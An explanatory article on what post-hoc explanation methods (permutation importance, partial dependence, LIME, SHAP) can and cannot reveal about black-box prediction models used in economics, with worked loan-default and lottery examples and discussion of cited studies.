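# Can black-box machine-learning models support economic interpretation? What post-hoc explanations recover and what they miss

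## What is a black-box model, and what would it mean to interpret one economically?

A black-box model is a fitted prediction model whose individual parameters don't show how the inputs relate to the output. Large neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees are the usual examples. Economists use such models because they predict well. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that machine-learning algorithms now predict many things better than classic economic models do, including bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and workers' future jobs and wages. That accuracy doesn't explain why the outcomes happen, or establish whether studying the model can reveal the reasons.

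### Supervised prediction

The models in question mostly come from supervised prediction. An analyst has records of past cases that contain both the inputs $x$ (say, a loan applicant's income and debt) and the outcome $y$ (whether the applicant defaulted), and wants a rule $f$ that turns inputs into a guess at the outcome. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each miss, for instance the squared difference between guess and outcome. Fitting a model means searching a set of candidate rules $\mathcal{F}$ for the one with the smallest average loss:

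$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Liang argues that economics and machine learning differ in how they choose $\mathcal{F}$, the set of candidate rules. An economist starts with a small set of rules whose structure is already interpretable, and accepts that even the best of them will miss some regularities. A machine-learning practitioner picks a set large enough to approximate almost any relationship, provided a computer can search it efficiently.

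"Prediction" here includes estimating things other than future events, and the inputs do not have to cause the outcome. The tutorial *Introduction to Machine Learning* gives the example of using a place's average temperature to guess its distance from the equator. The guesses would be quite good, although changing the temperature would not change the distance.

A flexible model can memorise the data, including the noise. Analysts therefore fit the model on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its error on another part that was not used in fitting, the test set. In cross-validation they rotate the parts so that each serves once as the test set. How they split the data depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of models for tabular data, gives the example of two people with the same transaction records. Someone looking for fraud among past transactions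 can test on a random sample of them, but someone trying to stop fraud in new transactions has to train on earlier records and test on later ones. A random split would overstate how well the second person's model will perform in use.

Small test sets also make it hard to tell which model predicts best. A simulated credit-default example in the teaching software *4Cast Lab* (2026) has 250 applicants, 51 of them in the test set. The program's chosen model clearly beats a naive benchmark, but 51 cases are too few to separate it from any of the nine alternatives. This matters for interpretation because models that predict about equally well can use income and debt in different ways.

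### The main kinds of model

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$, and fitting it means choosing the coefficients $\beta$. For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression passes the same sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. According to Cristescu and Giordano's *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025), logistic regression is still the predominant tool for predicting loan default.

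A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each fitted to a different random resample of the data. Each tree sorts applicants into groups by a series of questions (is income below $30,000? is debt above $10,000?) and predicts the group's average outcome for everyone in it.

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but grows them in sequence. Each new tree, usually a small one, is trained to correct the errors of the earlier trees, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' contributions.

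A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of what it receives, applies a nonlinear function and passes on the result. A network with only one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, if that layer has enough units.

For two decades, gradient-boosted trees were the strongest predictors on the kind of tables economists use. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that pretrained tabular models now rank well ahead of them on two broad benchmarks. These models are neural networks that developers train in advance on many other tables, so a user can supply a new dataset as context and get predictions without refitting. But when *Beyond IID* compared 11 models on 142 datasets in mid-2026, the pretrained ones did best on small datasets with random test splits, while boosted trees and conventional networks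 were still ahead on very large datasets and on predictions for unseen groups, such as a new country.

### Why a coefficient can be read and a weight cannot

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through a case with school grades from Portugal, on a scale of 0 to 20. A linear regression of the mathematics grade on the Portuguese grade gives

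$$\text{predicted maths grade} = 10.46 + 0.77 \times (\text{Portuguese grade} - 12.55).$$

The regression predicts a grade of about 10.5 in mathematics for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese. Pupils who score one point higher in Portuguese score on average 0.77 points higher in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A three-layer neural network trained on the same data, using all the recorded pupil attributes, reduces the mean squared error on the test set from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that gain presumably comes from the additional inputs, since the regression had only one. But no weight in the network can be interpreted the way the 0.77 can, because a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

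Part of the trouble is that many settings of the weights give exactly the same function. Take a network with one input $x$, say income, and ten hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j \tanh(w_j x)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight into unit $j$, $v_j$ is the weight out of it, and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve through the origin. Exchanging units 3 and 7, together with their weights, does not change the sum, and ten units have $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, flipping the signs of both $w_j$ and $v_j$ does not change the sum either. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) combines the two effects into a count of $2^N N!$ equivalent settings for a layer of $N$ units, or about 3.7 billion for ten units. Some other nonlinear functions do not allow the signs to be flipped but do allow the weights to be rescaled. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter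 Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that an analyst can then double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing any prediction.

So whether $w_1$ is positive or negative, large or small, is an accident of the training run. A convention could remove the ambiguity, for example by making every $v_j$ positive and ordering the units by size. The weights would still be unreadable one by one. What an economist wants to know is the partial effect of income, meaning the change in the prediction when income rises slightly and everything else stays fixed. In the network above that is

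$$\frac{df}{dx} = \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j w_j \big(1 - \tanh^2(w_j x)\big),$$

which involves all twenty weights and takes a different value at each level of income. In a linear regression the partial effect is $\beta$, at every income and for every applicant.

Joseph (2019) explains the contrast in econometric terms in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*. Economists usually hope that their parameters identify the data-generating process, the real process that produced the data. A neural network's parameters cannot do that, because different sets of parameter values describe the same model. Pretrained models are even further from this goal, because their developers fix the weights before any loan data arrive, so no weight can represent a fact about loans.

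The regression is easy to read because it assumes that the relationship between the grades is a straight line. If the true relationship is curved, 0.77 is only the slope of the best straight line through it.

### Correlation, nonlinearity and interaction

Two inputs are correlated when they tend to move together. People with high incomes usually take out larger loans, so a lender's files contain few low earners with very large debts. The files therefore give little evidence of how income matters among people with similar debts.

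A relationship is nonlinear when the partial effect of an input changes with the input's level. Losing $500 a month can push a household living on $2,000 into arrears, while a household living on $20,000 may hardly notice.

Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Mortgage default is a well-measured example. A borrower is "underwater" if the debt exceeds the value of the house. Such a borrower might default because the house is no longer worth paying for, because of a misfortune such as losing a job, or only when both conditions hold. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, linked mortgage and bank-account records for 3.2 million borrowers. They compared underwater defaulters with borrowers who defaulted although their houses were worth more than they owed, assuming that only a misfortune could explain the latter defaults. They estimate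 that misfortune alone explains 70% of underwater defaults, being underwater alone explains 6%, and the remaining 24% require both.

Responsibility is awkward to divide between negative equity and misfortunes because 24% of the defaults require both. Eliminating negative equity would prevent 30% of the defaults, and eliminating misfortunes would prevent 94%. Those shares add up to 124% because removing either condition would prevent the defaults that require both, so those defaults are counted twice.

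Nonlinearity and interaction describe how an outcome such as default depends on the inputs, while correlation describes only how the inputs relate to each other.

### Three questions about one loan model

Suppose a lender has a black-box model that predicts default from income and debt. Real models are not much more elaborate. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) studies 1,344,936 loans from the online lender LendingClub, and its smallest set of inputs is the loan amount, the borrower's annual income, the interest rate and the ratio of debt to income. "Interpreting" such a model can mean at least three things.

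The lender's forecaster wants to know what the model computes, such as how much the predicted probability of default would fall if the same applicant had $5,000 less debt. The answer depends only on the fitted function, so anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the debt entry and running the model again. An explanation that gets such answers right is faithful to the model, whether or not the model describes the economy correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues call this kind of work model audit and distinguish it from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the world.

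A researcher who studies household debt may want to know whether, in the population, borrowers with more debt default more often than others with the same income, and by how much. For this question, the model is only an estimate of the answer, and it can be wrong where data are thin or where the fitting procedure smoothed over a sharp change in the true relationship. The researcher also has to specify the population. The LendingClub study covers loans that the company accepted and that have since ended, so any pattern in it concerns people whom a lender had already approved. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) finds that applied work often moves from claims about a model's predictions to claims about actual outcomes without acknowledging the change.

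A policymaker wants to know the effect of an intervention, such as whether fewer people would default if the government wrote down their debts. *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (Ganong and Noel, 2018) provides direct evidence for American mortgages after the 2008 crisis. It studies a federal programme that offered underwater borrowers two kinds of relief. Both cut monthly payments by the same amount for five years, and one also forgave part of the debt. A cutoff in the official formula steered otherwise similar borrowers towards one or the other. Borrowers on the side that received about $30,000 more in forgiveness defaulted just as often as those on the other side. At a different cutoff, borrowers received larger cuts in their monthly payments while the total value of what they owed stayed about the same, and the default rate fell by six percentage points, from 32%.

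Borrowers with more debt relative to the value of their house default more often. A model could pick up that pattern correctly, and an explanation could describe the model accurately, but a policymaker who forgave debt on that basis would still have spent a great deal of money without reducing defaults. Ganong and Noel suggest that heavily indebted borrowers had often bought near the peak of the boom and were less creditworthy in other respects, or lived where the local economy had suffered in other ways. The borrowers they studied still owed more than their houses were worth after the write-down, so forgiveness large enough to let people sell their houses might work differently.

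Economists often want to know the mechanism as well as the effect. In the mortgage case, the two experiments together suggest that people default when they run short of cash, and that the total they owe matters much less. Liang argues that knowing the mechanism makes a model useful beyond the setting that produced it, because a government can then see what to change. The textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) stresses that a dataset does not determine which kind of question it is used to answer; the same table of loans can be used for a description, a prediction or a causal claim. Freiesleben and colleagues add that analyzing a prediction model yields only associations unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

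### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that an analyst computes after fitting the model, without changing it. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. Analysts can instead restrict $\mathcal{F}$ from the start to rules that people can read, such as linear regressions, short decision trees and generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each input and add up the heights of the curves.

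*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for readable models wherever the stakes are high. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), gives one of the reasons, which is that an explanation that approximates a black box must be imperfect, because a perfect one could replace the black box. This argument is stronger against explanations that act as a simplified copy of the whole model than against answers to narrow questions. For example, a calculation of how far one applicant's predicted risk falls with $5,000 less debt can be exact without replacing the model.

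A model designed to be readable shows a forecaster how it makes predictions, but it doesn't show a policymaker what would happen if a policy changed. Liang retells a case from medicine in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate was a neural network. A less accurate model made of readable rules classed patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Anyone who had read the rule as causal would have sent them home. The researchers could not tell what similar rules the neural network might contain, and they deployed a logistic regression instead.

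## Why do economists say that black boxes cannot explain?

Economists who call black boxes useless for explanation are usually making several complaints at once. Some are about opacity, where nobody can tell what the model is doing. Others are about how analysts fit such models or the assumptions built into them, and these would apply even to a model that anyone could read. Post-hoc explanations can only help with the complaints about opacity.

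### Predicting outcomes and estimating parameters

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among people who analyse data. Both picture nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. Data modellers assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression with random noise, and draw conclusions from the estimated parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were data modellers, and thought this had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

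Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction for economists but are more cautious about what algorithms can do. Machine learning aims to predict the outcome $y$ well, while many economic questions require good estimates of $\beta$, the parameters that link $y$ to the inputs. Analysts can check a prediction against the outcome, but they never observe $\beta$, so they need assumptions about the data-generating process to argue that an estimate is close to it. Good results on a test set therefore don't directly measure how accurate a model's coefficients are.

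Mullainathan and Spiess demonstrate the danger with house values from the 2011 American Housing Survey. They predicted the logarithm of a home's value from 150 variables, including the number of rooms, the floor area and the region. They fitted several models to 10,000 homes and tested them on another 41,808. Ordinary linear regression explained 41.7% of the variation among the test homes and a random forest explained 45.5%. (On its own training data the forest explained 85.1%.)

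The LASSO, a variant of linear regression, came in between at 43.3%. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_k \beta_k x_{ik}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|.$$

The second term penalises large coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Many coefficients are exactly zero as a result, so the LASSO in effect selects variables. Here it dropped the number of dining rooms. An economist might conclude that dining rooms don't matter to house values once the other variables are known.

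To test whether such a conclusion would hold up, Mullainathan and Spiess divided all 51,808 homes at random into ten parts and fitted the LASSO separately to each. They kept $\lambda$ the same so that the penalty could not cause differences between the models. The ten models predicted about equally well. Each left out more than half of the variables, but the omitted variables varied between models, with few stable patterns. The number of rooms and the floor area, for example, are correlated, so either can replace the other in a prediction. Which one the LASSO selects depends on which homes are in the sample.

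In a conventional regression containing both variables, large standard errors would reveal the problem. The LASSO doesn't supply standard errors, and Mullainathan and Spiess cite theoretical work showing that, under some conditions, nobody can estimate them reliably after using the data to choose the variables. The coefficients are also biased. If the LASSO drops floor area, the coefficient on rooms includes some of the effect of floor area. The LASSO can find the right variables in large samples if only a few matter and the irrelevant ones are nearly unrelated to them, but Mullainathan and Spiess doubt that these conditions are realistic for houses.

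The LASSO, however, is not a black box. It produces a linear equation whose coefficients are all visible, so opacity can't have caused the problem. An explanation tool would correctly report that one model relies on rooms and another on floor area, which the analyst could already see. More flexible models are exposed to the same problem, since they can fit many more functions and there are therefore more near-equivalent models to choose from. Mullainathan and Spiess accept that a model that predicts new cases well must have found some structure, but its coefficients are a poor guide to what that structure is.

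### Weights and functions

Many settings of a neural network's weights give exactly the same predictions, so Joseph argues that the weights do not identify the data-generating process. This objection is correct, but it only rules out interpreting the weights. All of those settings have the same partial effects, so a forecaster who asks how predicted default changes with debt gets the same answer from each. Joseph therefore proposes studying the fitted function, assuming that it approaches the true relationship as the amount of data grows.

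That assumption can require a great deal of data. Joseph cites a 1982 result by the statistician Charles Stone about how fast any method can approach an unknown function if the analyst assumes only that the function is smooth. For a function with $n$ inputs that can be differentiated $p$ times, the error in the worst case shrinks with the number of observations $m$ no faster than

$$m^{-p/(2p+n)}.$$

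When $p=2$, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with two inputs, such as income and debt, and 4,096 times as much with twenty. These are worst-case figures, and real relationships are often simpler. Still, an economist who knows the correct form of the relationship and only has to estimate a fixed number of coefficients can halve the error with about four times as much data, however many inputs there are.

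### What a restricted set of rules provides

Assuming a form can also give the result a meaning. Liang illustrates this with lotteries. The outcome to predict is a lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure payment that a person considers just as good as the lottery. In a common one-parameter version of expected utility theory, a lottery that pays $z_i$ with probability $p_i$ has the certainty equivalent

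$$f_\alpha=\Big(\sum_i p_i z_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3, $\alpha$ is about 0.58. If $\alpha$ were 1, they would value the lottery at its average payoff of $5, so the distance below 1 measures their aversion to risk. The parameter can have this meaning because the formula excludes many other influences on choice, such as misjudging probabilities or having different attitudes to risk for losses and for gains.

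A random forest can fit the same valuations without any theory of risk. With enough data it will be very accurate, but no part of it corresponds to risk aversion.

Breiman replies that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and may be false if the model imitates nature poorly, even if the model is easy to read. It is also hard to check whether a model has the right form. In a simulated regression with seven inputs, Breiman found that standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear.

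Breiman also reanalysed records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. A logistic regression on all 19 variables lowered it to 17.4%, and variables 7 and 11 appeared most important from its coefficients. But a logistic regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest was wrong 12.3% of the time. When Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time, the forest's errors increased most for variables 12 and 17. A forest using either variable alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did not lower it.

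So the readable model's coefficients were a poor guide to which variables predict death, and the black box was a better one. Breiman also claims that greater accuracy brings more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. The hepatitis data are weak evidence for that, because the forest's advantage over the regression is about eight patients. Variables 12 and 17 are also highly correlated, so the forest can't show which of them matters to the disease, just as the LASSO couldn't separate rooms from floor area.

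Linear models can also become unreadable. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), argues that they are not inherently easier to interpret than neural networks. Nobody can keep hundreds of coefficients in mind, and a coefficient on an input that nobody understands tells a reader little. The linear regression on house values had 150 variables, and even in that readable form it left out a great deal. Adding an interaction for every pair of variables would have required more coefficients than there were homes in the training data.

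Macroeconomic forecasters often compress their inputs before fitting a model. In the Journal of Economic Perspectives (2017), James Stock and Mark Watson describe dynamic factor models, which summarise a large number of economic series in a handful of common factors. Forecasters often estimate these factors as principal components, the weighted averages that capture as much as possible of the series' joint movement. A coefficient on the fourth such average is hard to interpret in economic terms. Because the model is linear, multiplying that coefficient by a series' weight in the average still gives a partial effect that is the same at every level of the inputs. But by Lipton's argument, a linear form does not guarantee economic meaning. The $\alpha$ in the lottery formula has economic meaning because it comes from a theory of how people choose.

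### Prediction in a new setting

One defence of black boxes draws on the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player does not solve equations before each shot, but a theory that treats him as if he did may predict his shots very well. By that standard, an accurate neural network is acceptable even if its internal workings are unrealistic.

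However, Friedman wanted theories that predict the consequences of changes in circumstances. A random test set contains cases from the same circumstances as the training data, so predicting them accurately is a weaker achievement. Friedman also recognised that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite body of evidence, and he favoured simple ones that apply widely. Whether black boxes meet his standard depends on how well they predict outside the settings their training data came from.

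Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, ran such a test on risk preferences. They collected certainty equivalents for two-outcome lotteries from 44 groups of experimental subjects, averaging about 2,750 observations per group. They compared two economic models with two black boxes. The economic models were expected utility theory, with one parameter, and cumulative prospect theory, whose four parameters allow for misjudged probabilities and different attitudes to gains and losses. The black boxes were a random forest and a kernel regression, which predicts from the outcomes of similar lotteries.

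When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the models within the same group, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the forest's. The researchers then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for every possible pairing. They divided each error by the smallest error any method achieved when fitted to the target group, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, which means the forest transferred just as well at its best but had much larger errors at its worst.

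The black boxes did worse than the other methods when the lotteries changed, because they then had to extrapolate. The data don't suggest that the main cause was flexible models picking up quirks of the people they were trained on. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that used almost the same 27 lotteries in different countries. Among those groups, the ranges of raw error were indistinguishable across the methods, although the people differed.

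Andrews and colleagues give a stylised example in which two models are fitted to one observation, that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Each model then predicts the value of a lottery that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, which people are assumed to value at $11. Expected utility with $\alpha=0.58$ predicts $10.87. A decision tree predicts $3 for every lottery, including this one, which pays at least $10.

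The real data show the same pattern. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. A simple rule fitted to the results estimates the forest's error at 5.47 times that of prospect theory for models trained on one of those groups, and 1.43 times for models trained on any other group.

This is good evidence that the economic models captured something general about choices under risk, but the case favours theory, because economists had studied choices between simple lotteries for decades and few areas of economics have formulas as well tested. The gap also narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups at once, and they did not test the pretrained tabular models that have since appeared. Liang cites one similar result from development economics, where structural models gave better recommendations than black boxes for cash-transfer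 programmes in new places. She considers the evidence too limited to show how widely the pattern holds. New policies can add a further difficulty, because people may change their behaviour in response to them (the Lucas critique).

### Giving reasons for a forecast

Public institutions have to justify their decisions. When British inflation moves more than one percentage point from its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it. The governor could not meet this requirement by citing only a neural network's output. Joseph, writing at the Bank, lists ethical, legal and economic concerns about opaque models as well as technical ones.

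Biostatisticians told Breiman that doctors can interpret logistic regression and would choose it over a more accurate black box. He answered that the goal is accurate information and that interpretability is only one way of getting it. That answer works better for a researcher than for a central bank, which has to persuade people who cannot rerun its models.

A forecast can be wrong even when the forecaster can explain it. Stock and Watson show that the median professional forecast for American employment was still for a mild recession well after the 2008 financial crisis had begun. But if forecasters state their reasons, outsiders can at least notice what is missing.

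A demand for reasons may be about the model or about the economy. A committee member may ask why the model forecasts 4% inflation this quarter when it forecast 3% last quarter, and the answer might be that energy prices rose and the model responds strongly to them. The finance minister is more likely to ask why inflation is high. A faithful explanation of the model answers the committee member's question but not the minister's, and the Bank risks presenting an explanation of the forecast as an explanation of inflation.

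### Which objections a better explanation tool could meet

A better explanation tool could fully resolve the objection that nobody can read a network's weights, because it would describe the fitted function directly. It could also provide an institution's reasons for a forecast, if the explanation is faithful and the institution presents it as an account of the model.

Post-hoc explanations can only partly answer the function-class objection. A plot of a random forest's predictions might show that people value lotteries below their average payoff, and an economist could recognise this as risk aversion. The economist would still have to propose a formula like the one with $\alpha$ and show that a single value of $\alpha$ fits lotteries outside the data.

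No explanation tool could resolve the other objections by itself. The ten LASSO models were already transparent, and choosing between rooms and floor area requires either data in which the two vary separately or an assumption from outside the data. A tool might show that a decision tree predicts $3 for every lottery, which would warn anyone planning to use the tree elsewhere, but the tool would not change the prediction.

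## How do the main methods explain a model?

Permutation importance, partial dependence, LIME and SHAP can all be applied to a fitted model without examining its internal workings. The analyst changes some of the inputs, runs the model again, and records how its predictions or errors change. The methods differ in which inputs the analyst changes, what replaces them, and how the analyst averages the results. They can therefore give different numbers for the same input of the same model, and all of them can be correct.

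A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences visible. Suppose a lender's model has two yes-or-no inputs, high debt and unemployment, and predicts these probabilities of default:

| | No high debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 10% | 30% |
| Unemployed | 20% | 60% |

Half of the borrowers have high debt and half are unemployed. The two inputs are independent, so a quarter of the borrowers fall in each of the four combinations and the average prediction is 30%. High debt raises predicted risk by 20 percentage points for employed borrowers and by 40 points for unemployed borrowers, so the inputs interact.

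### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one input. The analyst needs the fitted model, a loss function and a set of cases with known outcomes, preferably a test set. The analyst computes the average loss and then shuffles one column, such as debt status, so that each borrower has a randomly chosen borrower's debt status but keeps their own employment status and outcome. The analyst computes the loss again without refitting the model, and the rise in the loss is the importance of debt.

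Breiman introduced the shuffling procedure for forests in *Random Forests*, testing each tree on the cases left out of its random resample. One example predicts the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the forest's error rate. A forest trained on that issue alone had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

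Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the measure for any fitted model $f$. Let $x_1$ be the input of interest, $x_2$ the remaining inputs, and $x_1'$ the value of $x_1$ for another randomly chosen person. The two losses are

$$e_{\text{orig}} = \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x_1, x_2),\, y\big), \qquad e_{\text{switch}} = \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x_1', x_2),\, y\big).$$

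The importance of $x_1$ is either the ratio $e_{\text{switch}}/e_{\text{orig}}$ or the difference $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on that input. An analyst can average over every possible pair of people so that the result doesn't depend on a single random shuffle.

For the loan model, assume first that outcomes equal predictions, perhaps because each row of the data is a large group of borrowers and the outcome is the group's default rate. The original error is then zero. After the analyst shuffles debt, half the rows happen to keep the right value. In the other half the prediction is off by 20 points for the employed and by 40 for the unemployed, so the mean squared error is

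$$\tfrac12 \times \frac{20^2 + 40^2}{2} = 500.$$

The same calculation for unemployment gives $\tfrac12 \times (10^2 + 30^2)/2 = 250$.

Individual borrowers either default or don't, so even a model with the correct probabilities makes errors. In this example, its mean squared error would be 1,750 before any shuffling. Shuffling would still add 500 or 250, because the randomness in the outcomes raises the error equally before and after. But the ratios would be only 1.29 and 1.14, so a ratio depends on how predictable the outcome is as well as on how the model uses the input.

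Analysts sometimes remove an input and refit the model instead. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the input. Without debt, the best predictions in the example are 20% for the employed and 40% for the unemployed, and the mean squared error is 250, half of what shuffling produces. The error is lower because the refitted model is fitted without debt, while the original model still uses the shuffled debt values.

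Permutation importance has no sign. It does not show whether debt raises or lowers the predicted risk, or for whom.

### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with an input. The method requires a fitted model and a sample of inputs, but no outcomes. The analyst assigns the same value of one input to everyone in the sample, leaves their other inputs alone, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. For input $j$ at the value $v$, its height is

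$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\, x_{i,-j}\big),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all of person $i$'s inputs except $j$.

If every borrower in the example had high debt, the average prediction would be $(30+60)/2 = 45\%$. If none did, it would be $(10+20)/2 = 15\%$, so partial dependence rises by 30 percentage points with debt. It rises by 20 points with unemployment, from 20% to 40%.

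But the 30-point change is an average of 20 points for some borrowers and 40 for others. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman 2001), which introduced these plots along with gradient boosting, identifies two cases in which the curve fully describes how the model uses an input: when the input's contribution is added to that of the other inputs, and when it multiplies theirs. The loan model is multiplicative, since debt triples the predicted risk and unemployment doubles it ($10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$). The partial dependence curves also triple and double, so an economist can apply these ratios to every borrower, but the differences in the curves are averages that match no individual borrower.

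The curve for debt does not show which reading is correct. As a check, Friedman suggests also plotting the predictions for a few randomly chosen people. In the example, one line would rise from 10% to 30% and another from 20% to 60%.

When inputs are correlated, assigning every value of an input to everyone can also create people with combinations of characteristics that rarely occur. Accumulated local effects are an alternative designed for that case.

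### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model, usually a linear regression with few inputs, to the black box's predictions for variants of that case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME as a method for any model that an analyst can run. It doesn't need observed outcomes, but the analyst has to decide how to generate the variants and how to measure their distance from the original case.

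The analyst first describes the case $x$ as a list of features that are present or absent, such as the words in a document. Switching random selections of them off produces a variant $z$, which has a simplified on-off description $z'$. The black box supplies a prediction $f(z)$ for each variant. The explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

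The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original case grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations, in practice by limiting the number of features they can include. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 variants.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The model was right on 94% of the held-out messages. But the explanation of one prediction gave large weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so no one could have detected the problem from the accuracy figure.

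In the loan model, a borrower who has high debt and is unemployed has only four possible variants, including the original. A linear surrogate that weights all four equally has an intercept of 5% and slopes of 30 points for debt and 20 points for unemployment, the same as the rises in partial dependence. For borrowers with neither trait, high debt only, unemployment only and both, the surrogate predicts 5%, 35%, 25% and 55%, while the model predicts 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%. The surrogate is off by 5 points in every case, but it still reproduces 93% of the variance of the model's predictions.

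Weighting the variants by distance changes the slopes to 33.3 and 23.3 if each changed input halves a variant's weight. As the width $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the slopes approach 40 and 30, which is how much this borrower's predicted risk would fall without the debt or with a job. The width therefore determines whether LIME describes this borrower or something closer to borrowers in general, so a LIME result is hard to interpret if the analyst doesn't report the width.

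Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the variants and showing users the result.

According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, LIME by default sorts the values of each numerical input into four equal-sized groups. The coefficient on income then compares variants in the applicant's own income group with variants outside it, which is not the partial effect of income. The analyst has to turn the grouping off to get closer to that effect.

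### SHAP

SHAP also explains one prediction, by assigning each input a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for calculating these shares from cooperative game theory. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to share a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

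The analyst needs the model, the case and a background sample of other cases. Let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. For the borrower with high debt and no job:

- With nothing known, the expected prediction is the average, 30%.
- With only the debt known, it is $(30+60)/2 = 45\%$.
- With only the unemployment known, it is $(20+60)/2 = 40\%$.
- With both known, it is 60%.

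Debt adds 15 percentage points if it becomes known before unemployment ($45-30$) and 20 if it becomes known after ($60-40$). SHAP averages the two orders and attributes 17.5 points to debt. Unemployment adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its attribution is 12.5. The two attributions sum to 30 points, the difference between this borrower's 60% and the average of 30%.

With $M$ inputs, the attribution to input $i$ is

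$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. Joseph writes out the case of three inputs. An input's contribution has weight 1/3 when it comes first, 1/6 after each of the other two alone, and 1/3 when it comes last.

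The borrower's predicted risk would fall by 40 points without the high debt, but SHAP attributes only 17.5 points to the debt. The SHAP value is smaller because SHAP compares this borrower with an average over all borrowers, half of whom have high debt, and divides the interaction effect between the two inputs.

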